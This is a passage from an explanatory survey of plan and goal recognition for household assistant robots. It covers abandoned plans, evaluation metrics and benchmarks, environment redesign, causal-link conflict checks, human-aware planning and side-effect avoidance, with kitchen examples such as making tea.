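A paused plan can look the same as an abandoned one until the person returns to it. Geib and Goldman rejected the assumption that people always return to an interrupted goal, and doubted that people would reliably announce that they had dropped one. A household robot could give the old plan a low probability instead of deleting it, so that it can recognise the plan quickly if the person comes back for the mug.

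*Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) describes a program that looks for steps that lead away from a goal. It estimates the distance to the goal before and after every action, and flags an action if the distance grows and the action isn't among the next ones it predicted from the goal's landmarks. In one example, a truck loads a box, unloads it and drives off without it before coming back, so a delivery that needs eight actions takes twelve.

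The program infers that a person has abandoned a goal when the proportion of flagged actions exceeds a tolerance, which Pereira and colleagues compare to the observer's patience. With a tolerance of 0.3, the program accepts one flagged action out of five but infers abandonment if there are two. It can also rule out a goal immediately if the person has made it impossible, for instance by throwing away the last tea bag.

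This test would ignore washing a plate, because that takes the person no further from making tea, but it would flag emptying the kettle. The test detected abandonment in nearly all of the cases it was tried on. Those cases were planning problems in which the observer already knew the goal and saw every action, whereas a kitchen robot may not know the goal or see everything the person does.

### People who plan only a little way ahead

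People often start before they have worked out the whole plan, so they go the wrong way, notice and turn back. Noisily rational models treat each wrong step as a separate error. If each has a probability of 0.12, five in a row have a probability of about one in 40,000, even though a single bad plan could explain all five.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who considers a limited number of possible future states, picks a promising one and carries out the steps that lead to it. They plan again when they run out of steps or something unexpected happens. The number of states they can consider varies at random, and their search tends to favour states that seem to be on an efficient route to the goal.

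The observer keeps many guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it. It extends a guess only when the partial plan runs out or no longer matches the situation, so it never has to work out a full plan for every goal in advance. It can also bring back a goal it dropped, and revise a guessed plan from around the point where the person departed from that plan.

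In one test, a character in a maze wants one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. The character picks up a key, then turns back for a second one it will need later. The recogniser first rates the yellow gem as most likely, then correctly switches to blue when the character turns back. In another maze, the character wastes its only key on the nearest door and can no longer reach the blue gem. The recogniser still identifies blue as the goal. Ramírez and Geffner's method can't do this, because it assumes the person can always reach their goal.

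Eight people judged ten of these recordings, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans. The recogniser's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a noisily rational model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested it on recordings of five people acting in the maze and in a word-building task. Three quarters of the way through each recording, it ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73 per cent of the time in the word task, which had five. These were small pilot studies, but they include real people's behaviour, which most tests of plan recognition lack.

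The model assumes that the goal never changes, so it treats turning back as poor planning. It also handles false beliefs only partly. Suppose the person goes to the left-hand cupboard for tea bags that someone has moved to the counter. Replanning explains why they turn to the counter once they see the empty shelf. But the model plans from the true state of the kitchen, so it cannot explain well why they went to the cupboard. To explain that, the recogniser also has to model what the person believes, as Ramírez and Geffner did with the man searching two drawers.

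### A slip or a new goal

In an example from *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, someone making soup chops an onion and then picks up a plate, which the soup recipe doesn't use. A recogniser can't tell from the plate alone whether the person made a mistake, is doing a separate errand or has decided to cook something else. In the robot study by Ghose and colleagues, an action that fits no tracked recipe counts as a switch, so a slip can make the robot start looking for a new goal.

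A person's next action often helps a lot in judging whether they have switched plans. Suppose someone making tea takes down a bowl. Beforehand, there was a 5 per cent chance that they would switch to soup. Someone who wants soup takes a bowl next half the time, while someone who still wants tea takes one by mistake 5 per cent of the time. A slip therefore scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and a switch scores 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Dividing each score by their sum gives tea a probability of 0.66 and soup 0.34.

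Suppose that putting the bowl back is 30 times more likely after a slip than after a switch, and that opening a soup packet is 30 times more likely after a switch. If the person then puts the bowl back, the probability that they want tea rises to 0.98. If they open a soup packet instead, the probability that they want soup rises to 0.94. The robot can leave both the mug and the bowl where they are until it sees the person either correct the action, which suggests a slip, or build on it, which suggests a new goal.

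A sudden change in the robot's beliefs may also mean that its first guess was wrong. In the maze example, the recogniser changed its answer from yellow to blue, but the character had wanted the blue gem all along. When the first guess was wrong, the person's earlier actions are still part of their current plan. If the robot treats the change as a switch, it may clear away things the person fetched for the goal they still have.

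People sometimes make a mistake and carry on without correcting it or changing their plan. If someone spoons salt into their tea, then stirs it and lifts the mug, the stirring and lifting still fit the goal of drinking tea. The robot can infer that goal correctly and still miss the mistake, unless it also checks each action against what the plan requires. Even then, it might have to ask whether the salt was intended, because a few people like salt in their tea.

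## Testing the recogniser

Before a recogniser controls anything an assistant does, its designer needs to know how often it is wrong and how early in a plan it becomes reliable. Researchers measure this in several ways, some of which can make a weak recogniser look strong.

### Scoring a single answer

Suppose a designer tests a kitchen recogniser four times, with tea, coffee and soup as the candidate goals:

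| True goal | Goals returned | Includes the true goal | Correct share of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea | Yes | 1 |
| Coffee | Tea, coffee | Yes | 1/2 |
| Soup | Tea, coffee, soup | Yes | 1/3 |
| Coffee | Tea | No | 0 |

*Accuracy* usually means the proportion of tests in which the answer includes the true goal, here 3/4, or 75 per cent. *Spread* is the average number of goals in an answer, here 7/4, or 1.75. *Positive predictive value* (PPV), which some papers call precision, is the proportion of returned goals that are correct. Three of the seven returned goals were correct, so the PPV is 43 per cent. Averaging the last column gives 46 per cent because it weights each test equally, however many goals the recogniser returned.

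A recogniser can raise its accuracy by listing more goals, which is why the soup test counts as a success even though the robot learned nothing from it. Gusmão and colleagues report a similar result for GPT-4o on a set of problems with only two candidate goals. With a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent for accuracy, but it listed 1.9 goals on average. Its PPV was 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent it would have got by always listing both. The landmark recogniser scored lower for accuracy, at 87 per cent, but its PPV was 80 per cent. A longer answer can still be useful to an assistant, since "tea or coffee" is enough for a robot to leave the mug where it is.

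Some papers define "accuracy" differently. Abdelwahed and colleagues treat every candidate as a separate yes-or-no question, so a recogniser gets credit for each wrong goal it rejects. The four kitchen tests then contain 12 questions. The recogniser got five wrong, by returning four false goals and missing a true one, so it scores 7/12, or 58 per cent. If the designer added 17 more drinks to the list and the recogniser gave the same answers, it would make five errors on 80 questions and its score would rise to 94 per cent. With 20 candidates, a recogniser that never returned any goal would score 95 per cent.

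Readers can't always tell from the label in a paper which meaning applies. Pereira and colleagues print a formula that counts rejected goals, but they report the proportion of problems in which the recogniser's answer includes the true goal. Anyone comparing two papers has to check the calculation behind each paper's scores.

Speed needs a similar check. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) divides running time into preparation time and time per answer. Once a robot is watching someone cook, only the time per answer matters.

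### Scoring answers over time

An assistant needs an answer after every action, so a single score for the whole plan isn't enough. The *convergence point* is the fraction of the plan's actions completed when the recogniser's answer becomes right and stays right. Suppose someone takes ten actions to make tea. The recogniser's best guess is soup after the first action, tea after the second and third, coffee after the fourth, and tea from then on. It converged after five actions, so its convergence point is 5/10 = 0.5. If the final answer is wrong, the recogniser never converged. The designer should report those runs separately, because omitting them would make the recogniser look better than it is.

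Nobody can know the convergence point until the plan is over. While the person is still cooking, the robot can use only its own probabilities to judge whether to trust its answer, so calibration matters. For example, a recogniser is overconfident if it gives 50 guesses a probability of 0.8 each and only 30 of them are right.

The designer should check calibration separately for early and late answers. Suppose the recogniser gives a probability of 0.8 in 50 early answers, of which 30 are right, and in 50 late answers, all of which are right. Its overall calibration looks perfect, because 80 of the 100 answers are right, but an assistant that relied on the early answers would be wrong two times in five. A well-calibrated recogniser can also be useless. If a household makes tea, coffee and soup in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a recogniser that always gives those probabilities is well calibrated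 but takes no account of what the person does.

A recogniser's early overconfidence can go unnoticed when its guess turns out to be right. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian at an intersection whose path so far fits two of the four exits. A recogniser that puts nearly all its probability on one of them has made an error, even if the pedestrian later takes that exit. Accuracy doesn't reflect this error because it depends only on the top answer. Anschel and Keren argue that ordinary classifiers are prone to this overconfidence because their training rewards them for putting all the probability on the labelled goal, even when the evidence fits several.

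Anschel and Keren's recogniser learns from recordings how people move towards each destination. It generates a path to each candidate destination that fits the movements so far, then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the candidates. They tested it on simulated robots and on real recordings of pedestrians at intersections and vehicles at roundabouts. In all three settings, it continued to treat several destinations as possible while the path was ambiguous, whereas older tracking methods and classifiers settled on one or became overconfident. However, it assumes that the true destination is on a known list.

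### The usual benchmarks

Researchers have tested most symbolic and probabilistic methods in much the same way. Ramírez and Geffner published problems in six planning domains, and Pereira and colleagues extended the collection to 15, including stacking blocks, delivering packages, running a lift and preparing meals. For each problem, a planner produces a plan for the true goal. The recogniser gets the candidate goals and 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent of the plan's actions. Four domains also have noisy versions, in which each set of observations includes at least two false ones and the partial sets cover 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the plan.

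In this benchmark, "10 per cent visible" means a tenth of the actions, chosen at random from the whole plan, not the first tenth, as Gusmão and colleagues explain. For a ten-action tea plan, the one visible action could be the last, pouring water onto the tea bag, which reveals the goal. A robot in a kitchen may have seen every action so far, but it can't see any that are still to come. A good score at 10 per cent therefore doesn't show that a recogniser works near the start of a plan.

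Other tests reveal the plan from the beginning. *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition* (2024) reports precision after successive fractions of the actions in all 15 domains. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* does the same, but its results depend heavily on the set of goals. The framework's early predictions were mostly wrong in the kitchen domain. In a second domain, Monroe, the framework and the older symbolic recogniser were both always right from 30 per cent of the plan onwards. Most goals in Monroe diverge after a few actions, while many of the kitchen's meals begin the same way. The researchers had also left out the Monroe problems that took the older recogniser too long.

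Averages across domains can hide such differences. At 10 per cent visibility, 246 of Gusmão and colleagues' 429 problems involved stacking blocks, so their overall figures mostly reflect performance on that one puzzle. Shamir and colleagues complain that benchmarks, domains and test procedures vary from paper to paper, and have released two open-source libraries so that researchers can run different recognisers in the same environments.

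### Five plans for the same goal

The standard problems don't test whether a recogniser can cope with several different plans for one goal. Abdelwahed and colleagues also argue that the planners used to create these problems tend to produce certain kinds of plan, so a recogniser may do well only because it suits those plans. They generated five plans for each of Ramírez and Geffner's problems, using a planner that lists several plans instead of one, and then hid some of the actions in each plan at random.

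Their *Version Coverage Score* is the proportion of these versions that the recogniser solves. The landmark recogniser that found the right tower of blocks in one version out of five has a score of 0.2 for that tower. Abdelwahed and colleagues set a minimum score and count a goal as recognised only if the recogniser reaches it. The table shows how the landmark recogniser's average PPV, in per cent, changes as the minimum rises:

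| Actions visible | No minimum | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 57 | 45 | 31 | 22 | 13 |
| 30% | 85 | 78 | 70 | 61 | 49 | 35 |
| 50% | 91 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 70 | 54 |
| 70% | 95 | 95 | 93 | 90 | 87 | 77 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 93 |

The 13 per cent at the top right is the share of goals for which the recogniser solved all five versions, not its chance of being right about a single plan. A recogniser with an independent two-in-three chance of solving each version would solve all five only (2/3)⁵ = 13 per cent of the time. But the fall in the score as the minimum rises from one version to five does show that the recogniser solves some versions of a goal and fails on others. If it solved every version of some goals and no version of the rest, the score would stay the same.

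The bottom row suggests that a different plan causes little trouble by itself, since PPV falls by only two points when every action is visible. The large falls come when actions are also hidden, and each version had its own random selection of hidden actions. Some of the effect that Abdelwahed and colleagues attribute to planner bias may therefore come from which actions were visible. They could separate the two effects by hiding different actions from the same plan and measuring how much the results vary.

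Abdelwahed and colleagues also compare the landmark recogniser's accuracy on the two datasets. With a tenth of the actions visible, it was 85 per cent on the older dataset and 76 per cent on the new one. These results aren't directly comparable, because the recogniser had to solve all five versions for the new figure. The 76 per cent also includes credit for correctly rejected goals, so it can be much higher than the PPV, which was 13 per cent.

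It is still reasonable to demand all five from a household robot. Suppose one resident fills the kettle before taking a mug, and another takes the mug first. A robot that recognises only one of these routines could score reasonably well on average and still get in the other resident's way every morning.

### Tests with real people

People's behaviour is less tidy than even a set of five plans from a planner. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked 200 online workers to move through small grids to assigned goals. A model that assumed people take the shortest path predicted 71 per cent of the moves by participants held back for testing, while a neural network trained on other participants predicted 84 per cent. The shortest-path model may have missed some moves because people chose a different route of the same length,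 but a recogniser built on it would still count many ordinary moves as evidence against the true goal.

People also pause, and they pursue goals that are impossible. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, recruited 100 people to solve Sokoban puzzles, some of which had no solution. Participants thought for an average of 2.8 seconds when the goal was easy and 7.8 seconds when it was hard. In the impossible puzzles, they took about 15 steps before giving up. A standard benchmark contains neither behaviour, because it records actions without times and takes them from a planner's successful plans.

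The same people then watched a player and judged which of two goals the player had. In one set of puzzles, where only one goal was achievable, participants' average confidence in that goal was 0.56 before the player moved. Their confidence rose to 0.81 if the player moved towards that goal and fell to 0.24 if the player moved towards the impossible one. Timing had a smaller effect. When the moves revealed little, confidence in the easier goal rose from 0.69 to 0.86 after a short pause, but only to 0.75 after a long one. Whether a goal was achievable affected judgements mainly before any moves, and this effect may have been part of a general expectation that people choose easy goals.

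Zhang and colleagues compared these judgements with several models. The model that matched them best combined a preference for easy goals with a simulated player who works out the plan while moving. Ramírez and Geffner's method, which compares complete plans, matched them much less well. Adding timing didn't improve the match overall, although it helped in the puzzles that contrasted an easy goal with a hard one. As in the maze experiments by Baker and colleagues, agreement with human observers doesn't show that a model is right about the goal.

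Recordings of everyday tasks are closer to what an assistant will see. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) used sensor recordings of people cooking different recipes. The recording sessions were rather artificial, so the cooks may not have behaved as they would at home. Veerabadran and colleagues recorded people wearing camera glasses and gave the same multiple-choice questions to models and to people. People got 93 per cent right, and the best model in that comparison got 84 per cent. A human score is a useful reference point because some recordings may not show enough for anyone to identify the goal.

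When a planner generates the test data, the true goal is certain because the planner started from it, but with real people the researcher has to find it out. Kasumba and colleagues assigned the goals and Veerabadran and colleagues used scripts, which makes the record of each goal reliable but leaves participants little room to change their minds or want something unexpected. The developers in ProCodeBench chose their own work, but nobody asked them what they intended. A household study could let people do what they like and soon afterwards ask what they had intended, though they may not remember every change of plan.

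### Making goals easier to tell apart

Sometimes a recogniser can't identify the goal because the person has not yet done anything that distinguishes it. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) measure this with *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of actions someone following an optimal plan can take before their goal becomes clear. Despite the name, a higher number means the goals are harder to tell apart.

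In the five-step plan for tea, the tea bag can come fourth, after the two kettle steps and the mug. The plan for coffee differs only at that step. Someone who follows this order doesn't reveal which drink they are making until the fourth action, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 3, even though taking out the tea bag first would reveal the goal immediately.

To find the number, Keren and colleagues have a planner direct two imaginary people for each pair of goals, with one person pursuing each goal. The planner gets a discount for every action the two take together, so it keeps them together for as long as it can. The discount must be too small to make a detour worthwhile. The point where they separate gives the value for that pair, and the highest value among all pairs is the result for the whole setting.

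A designer can then change the setting to reduce the worst-case distinctiveness. In an example by Keren and colleagues, airport passengers can walk four steps before they have to turn towards domestic or international flights. Adding one barrier reduces the worst-case distinctiveness from 4 to 0 without lengthening either route. In the kitchen, the household could keep the tea bags and some mugs in one cupboard, and the coffee and the other mugs in another. Taking a mug would then reveal the drink, which reduces the number from 3 to 2, but only if people take the mug stored with their drink.

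The measure depends only on the pair of goals that is hardest to tell apart. If soup had its own pan for heating water, the robot could recognise soup from the first action, but the result would still be 3 because of tea and coffee. The measure also leaves out differences between plans for the same goal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) includes a stricter measure, worst-case *plan* distinctiveness, which is the longest beginning that any two plans share. Making tea in a mug and making it in a pot both begin with the kettle, so a robot may know that the person wants tea before it knows whether they need the pot.

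The 2014 method assumes that people act optimally, but redesign can also help with people who don't. Kasumba and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate worst-case distinctiveness from a grid's layout and a model of how people move. A program then blocked or unblocked one cell at a time, choosing the change that seemed likely to help most. Another 200 workers walked through 30 grids in either their original or redesigned form. In the grids designed around the learned model of human behaviour, people with different goals shared fewer actions, and a Bayesian recogniser inferred their goals better from the early part of each walk.

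That recogniser used the same model of behaviour as the redesign, so another recogniser might benefit less. The grids also had only two goals each, and the program could change up to 20 cells, far more freedom than most people would give someone rearranging their kitchen. Kasumba and colleagues warn that better models of human behaviour could also make surveillance easier. The planning methods that make goals easier to recognise can also be used to hide them, which would help someone who wants to keep a plan secret, such as the person wrapping a birthday present.

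### A test for a kitchen recogniser

A designer could test a household recogniser in five steps:

1. Record people in their own kitchens, pursuing their own goals, and ask them soon afterwards what they were making and whether they changed their minds. Keep all the recordings of some people out of training, to see how the robot would cope with a guest.
2. Reveal each recording one action at a time from the beginning, and score every answer. Report the results separately for the period when the person's actions still fit several goals and for the period after that. In the first period, the recogniser should keep the goals open with calibrated probabilities. In the second, it should converge quickly.
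3. Leave one method out of the training data or plan library, such as making tea in the microwave, and test the recogniser on it. For each goal, report the proportion of methods that the recogniser handles as well as its average score.
4. Take each goal off the candidate list in turn and replay its recordings. Every goal still on the list is now wrong, so count how often one of them passes the probability at which the robot would act.
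5. Compare the objects the recogniser expected the person to need with the objects they went on to use. Mistaking coffee for tea does no harm to the mug, while a correct answer of "tea" may still leave out the pot.

The fourth step matters because an ordinary test always includes the true goal, so it can't show how confident the recogniser becomes in a wrong goal when the true one is missing.

The designer also needs enough recordings to support the probabilities the robot will rely on. If the recogniser is right in all of 20 independent tests, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. To support a claim that the rate is at least 95 per cent with the same confidence, it would have to be right in all of 59 tests. Recordings of one person making breakfast 59 times would not be enough, because they are too alike to count as independent tests.

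## Checking an action against the rest of the person's plan

A robot that has recognised the plans a person may be following can test its own next action against them before it moves. For each plan that is still possible, the test runs as follows:

1. List the steps the person still has to take, with the conditions, objects and space that each one needs.
2. Check whether the robot's action would undo any of those conditions.
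3. Check whether it would occupy any of those objects or spaces while the person needs them.
4. Check whether it would perform a step that the person is about to perform.

An action can pass one check and fail another. If the robot lifts a full kettle to wipe underneath, the water stays in the kettle, but the person can't switch the kettle on until the robot puts it back.

### What later steps depend on

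To find the conditions that matter, a robot can use *causal links*, which record which earlier step supplies what a later step needs. Levine and Williams define each link by a producer, the action that makes a condition true, and a consumer, the later action that requires it. Any action that would make the condition false in between is a threat. For tea, the links include:

| Producer | Condition | Consumer | Threat |
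|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the kettle | Water in the kettle | Boil the kettle | Emptying the kettle |
| Boil the kettle | Hot water | Pour | Topping up the kettle from the cold tap |
| Take a mug | Mug on the counter | Pour | Putting the mug in the dishwasher |
| Add a tea bag | Tea bag in the mug | Pour | Rinsing out the mug |

A link lasts only until the step that depends on it has happened. For example, emptying the kettle breaks the plan only if it happens before the person pours.

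The person may also depend on things they haven't touched. The tea bags were in the cupboard before anyone came into the kitchen, and the plan fails if the robot moves them. A planner can cover such cases by treating the starting state as a producer, as Levine and Williams do in their simulations.

The robot can also use causal links to work out which changes in the room it can ignore. In one of Levine and Williams's examples, Alice is pouring juice when her cat knocks the toaster oven onto the floor. Toasting a bagel requires a working toaster, so the robot infers that she will have cereal and adapts its help. If the cat had knocked over an empty vase, no link would have broken and the robot could have carried on.

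However, a link protects only what the model describes. If the model includes only the requirement that a mug be somewhere in the kitchen, moving the mugs to a high shelf breaks no link, even if the person has a sore shoulder and can't reach them.

### The risk of derailing the plan

The robot usually has several plans to check, and an action may break some of them and not others. The risk of derailing the person is the total probability of the plans that the action would break:

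R(a) = Σ P(π | O) × d(a, π).

The sum runs over the possible plans π. P(π | O) is the probability of plan π given the observations O, and d(a, π) is 1 if action a would break the plan and 0 otherwise. A plan counts as broken if the person would have to change it or take extra steps.

Suppose the kettle is full, and Bayes' rule has given tea a probability of 0.72, coffee 0.24 and soup 0.04. With one plan for each goal, the risks are:

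| Robot's action | Plans it would break | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Empty the kettle | Tea, coffee, soup | 0.72 + 0.24 + 0.04 = 1.00 |
| Put away the mugs | Tea, coffee | 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.96 |
| Put away the tea | Tea | 0.72 |
| Put away the coffee | Coffee | 0.24 |
| Wipe a far counter | None | 0 |

Checking only the most likely plan would be a mistake. A robot that assumed the person was making tea would classify putting away the coffee as harmless, and would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

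A goal may have several plans that need different things. Suppose this person makes tea in a pot a quarter of the time and in a mug otherwise. The probability of 0.72 for tea then splits into 0.54 for tea in a mug and 0.18 for tea in the pot, so putting away the teapot has a risk of 0.18. A robot that knew only the shortest plan for tea, which uses a mug, would have calculated a risk of 0.

A *top-k planner*, the kind of program Abdelwahed and colleagues used to build their dataset, can list the alternatives. Some of these planners find one plan, rewrite the problem to forbid it, and search again. But the first five plans may be the same steps in different orders, all using the same mug, so for this check the designer needs plans that differ in what they use.

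The calculation covers only the goals on the list. The designer can add an "other goal" entry, but the robot can't determine what that goal would need. If the entry has a probability of 0.08, the risk of putting away the mugs is between 0.88 and 0.96. The risk of wiping the far counter is between 0 and 0.08, since the person may have left something there for a goal that isn't listed.

The risk also doesn't measure how much damage an action would do. Emptying the kettle is certain to break the plan, but the person can refill it in seconds. Throwing away the last tea bag has a lower risk, 0.72, but could mean a trip to the shop.

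### Sharing objects and space

Many conflicts depend on timing. Before sorting the shopping on the worktop beside the kettle, the robot has to predict when the person will need that space. *Planning with Resource Conflicts in Human-Robot Cohabitation* (Chakraborti, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) does this with a *resource profile*, which gives the probability that the person will be using an object at each step. The robot works out a plan for each of the person's likely goals, then for each step adds up the probabilities of the plans that use the object at that step.

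Suppose that someone making tea would need the worktop in minutes 2 to 4, someone making coffee in minutes 3 to 5, and someone making soup in minutes 4 and 5:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the person needs the worktop | 0 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0 |

The robot should finish its sorting in the first minute or wait until the sixth. If it has to start earlier, the fifth minute is much safer than the fourth.

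Chakraborti and colleagues' planner weighs this overlap against the cost of the robot's own plan. It adds up the overlap over time, so using the worktop in minutes 3 and 4 scores 0.96 + 1.00 = 1.96, the expected number of minutes of conflict. The derailing risk for the same two minutes is 1.00, because it counts each plan once. The derailing risk is better for judging whether the robot will be in the way at all, and the summed overlap is better for judging how long.

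Their example is a search-and-rescue team with two medical kits. A commander will need the first kit during steps 7 to 12, and the robot needs a kit to treat someone in a hallway. The planner found three ways to deal with this:

- When it planned 12 steps ahead, the robot compromised by taking a longer route to fetch the second kit.
- When it could plan further ahead, it waited until the commander had finished with the first kit. The commander's own plan would bring that kit to the room where the robot was waiting, so the robot's plan became cheaper.
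- When it could communicate, it planned to borrow the first kit, return it to where the commander expected it, and ask the commander not to use it from step 7 to step 9.

Chakraborti and colleagues also simulated 360 problems in which the robot was unsure of the commander's goal. When the robot planned 10 steps ahead, the two came into conflict 53.3 per cent of the time, the same as when it followed the plan that took it the least effort. When it planned 16 steps ahead, the conflict rate fell to 6.6 per cent and its plans took about half as much effort. But the estimated chance that a kit would be available when the robot needed it fell from 1.0 to 0.25. The robot avoided conflict partly by relying on guesses about what the commander would do, which is acceptable when sorting shopping but not when treating an injured person.

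### Steps the person is about to take

If a person is likely to need a step done, they are also likely to do it themselves, which would make the robot's help redundant. For example, if there is a 0.96 chance that the person will need a mug, they will probably fetch one anyway. The robot should therefore check whether it can finish the step before the person starts it.

Levine and Williams demonstrated a simple way for a robot to avoid duplicating a worker's actions. Their robot helps to assemble part of an aircraft wing, a job that needs pliers and a temporary fastener. If the worker picks up one, the robot fetches the other. If the worker picks up both, the robot waits.

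Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Assistance Without Interruption*, go further and treat the person's plan as fixed. Their robot works alongside the person or between the person's steps, and must not take objects or space that the person needs. A neural network scores every combination of a robot action and a moment in the person's plan, then picks the best. The moment matters because, for example, bringing a knife helps little once the person has already fetched one. In one simulated task, cutting a tomato, the robot saved the person 29 small steps. When the network chose the action without considering the moment, the robot saved only 19.

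Across seven simulated household tasks, the robot saved an average of 29.4 steps and the person's task succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 9.9 steps and 83 per cent when GPT-4 chose the help. The system received the person's whole plan in writing, so a robot that had to infer the plan would probably do worse.

Real people also have to notice the help. If the robot puts a tea bag in the mug while the person is at the fridge, and the person doesn't look, they will add another and the tea will be too strong. If the robot has filled the kettle, the person may carry it to the tap before noticing that it's full. People act on what they believe about the kitchen, so the robot shouldn't assume the person knows a step is done until they move on to the next one.

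The robot can make its help easier to notice by leaving things in view where the next step will happen. A tea bag beside the mug works better than one inside it, because the person can see it and decide whether to use it. If the person can't see the result, as with salt in soup, the robot has to tell them what it did or leave the step to them.

Help that the person hasn't asked for must also be safe to leave unfinished. The person doesn't know the help is coming, so their plan has to work whether or not the robot succeeds. If the robot takes the mug off the counter to wash it and its battery runs out, the person has no mug for their tea. If it brings a clean mug before taking the dirty one, the person can make tea no matter when the robot stops.

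### Planning the robot's work around the person

Checking one action at a time can leave a robot stuck. It may start vacuuming the kitchen because nobody is there, then find that the person wants to cook before it has finished. *Human-aware planning* avoids this by forecasting what the person will do and planning all of the robot's actions around it.

Cirillo, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2009), in *A Human-Aware Robot Task Planner*, give the planner several possible *agendas* for the person, each with a probability and a list of actions and their durations. The designer adds rules that the robot must not break, such as never being in the same room as the person. The planner then produces a branching plan, and the robot chooses a branch based on what it sees the person do.

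They ran the system once in a real apartment, where a robot vacuum cleaner had to clean every room between 8 am and 1 pm. The recogniser narrowed six known agendas down to two similar ones, both containing breakfast, a rest in the living room and lunch. The robot's plan branched where the two agendas differed, and the robot followed one branch or the other depending on whether the system had detected that the person had finished resting. The forecast also included the extra cleaning that the kitchen floor would need after breakfast.

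The planner checks the rules in every situation it considers, so an unlikely agenda can rule out a robot action just as a likely one can. This protects the person well, but with many possible agendas the robot may be allowed to do very little. The planner also assumes that every action takes a fixed time, although the time a person takes to have breakfast, for example, usually varies.

Köckemann, Pecora and Karlsson (2014), in *Grandpa Hates Robots*, make the rules more flexible. Each of their *interaction constraints* has a condition and a list of ways to resolve it. In the example that gives the paper its title, the condition is that a robot might be in the same room as someone who hates robots. The planner can send the robot before or after the person's activity, or accept a social cost of 5. The designer sets a limit on the plan's total social cost, such as 100. The planner cannot accept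 a social cost to break other rules, such as those that forbid a robot to enter an occupied bathroom or work where a light sleeper is asleep.

The planner can also handle a partly known schedule. If the mother will be in the study from 7 am, either reading or working, the robots' plan has to satisfy the rules for both. If no plan can do this, the planner returns none. Köckemann and colleagues tested it on simulated days in a 20-room house with four robots and up to 12 people. The faster version solved nearly every problem within the 30-minute limit, which is fast enough for planning a day in advance but too slow for reacting to someone who has just opened a cupboard.

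To save time, the planner assumes that the robots' actions neither depend on what people do nor change what people need, so it would not detect by itself that emptying the kettle ruins the tea. A designer would have to write one rule for that conflict and another for the mugs, whereas a planner with causal links could derive both from the descriptions of the actions.

Levine and Williams's system, Pike, uses those links to recognise the person's plan and choose the robot's actions at the same time. It starts with a joint plan that contains choices for both the person and the robot, and works out in advance which combinations of choices succeed. Every choice the person makes rules out some of the robot's choices and some of the person's later ones. For example, when Alice takes a mug for coffee, she no longer has time to toast a bagel. Pike therefore infers that she will have cereal, and the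 robot fetches milk instead of cream cheese.

Levine and Williams compared Pike with a planner that guessed all the person's choices before starting and corrected wrong guesses later. Wrong guesses took extra time to undo, because a robot holding the coffee has to put it down before it can pick up the juice. Over 2,000 simulated problems, Pike finished 13.4 per cent faster on average. Without the delays for undoing mistakes, the advantage would have been only 2.2 per cent. The problems suited Pike because the person always chose first and each choice had exactly one correct response, so Pike could wait for the choice and never be wrong. The comparison therefore shows how much time is lost by guessing blindly, and a planner with a good recogniser might have come closer to Pike's speed.

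| Method | What it knows about the person | What the robot avoids | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and colleagues | Several possible agendas, with probabilities | Breaking a rule in any of them | Simulations and one run in an apartment |
| Köckemann and colleagues | A schedule with some activities uncertain | Breaking a rule, unless the social cost is acceptable | Simulations |
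| Chakraborti and colleagues | Likely goals and a plan for each | Using an object when the person probably needs it | Simulations |
| Levine and Williams | A joint plan with the person's choices left open | Choices that leave a later step without what it needs | Simulations and two robot demonstrations |

Pike's approach comes closest to what the robot needs in a shared kitchen, because it tracks what each later step depends on. But somebody has to write the joint plan, and working out the successful combinations can take a long time. In a separate test on 500 random plans, about a quarter hit a 30-minute limit. Pike also treats each of the person's choices as either possible or impossible, so it can't distinguish a 0.72 chance of tea from a 0.04 chance of soup. Levine and Williams were working on a version with probabilities, and left tests with users to future work.

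### Protecting the person without knowing the plan

If a robot can't identify what the person is doing, or if their goal may not be on its list of possible goals, it can still try to leave the kitchen in a state where the person can do most of what they might want. Research on *side effects*, the unintended changes an AI system makes while pursuing its own goal, offers several ways to do this.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the system an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible. Suppose a completed task is worth 1, and each remaining step multiplies its value by 0.9. With the kettle full, tea, coffee and soup each need four more steps, so each is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66. Emptying the kettle adds a step to all three, which lowers their average value by 0.07. Throwing away the last packet of soup makes soup impossible and lowers the average by 0.22.

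These scores weight the three tasks equally. If the robot weights them by the posterior instead, the penalty for throwing away the soup is only 0.04 × 0.66 = 0.03, less than for emptying the kettle. Weighting by the posterior protects what the person is doing now, while equal weights also protect what they might want tomorrow. A robot should probably use both, since a person who is making tea would still be annoyed to lose their soup.

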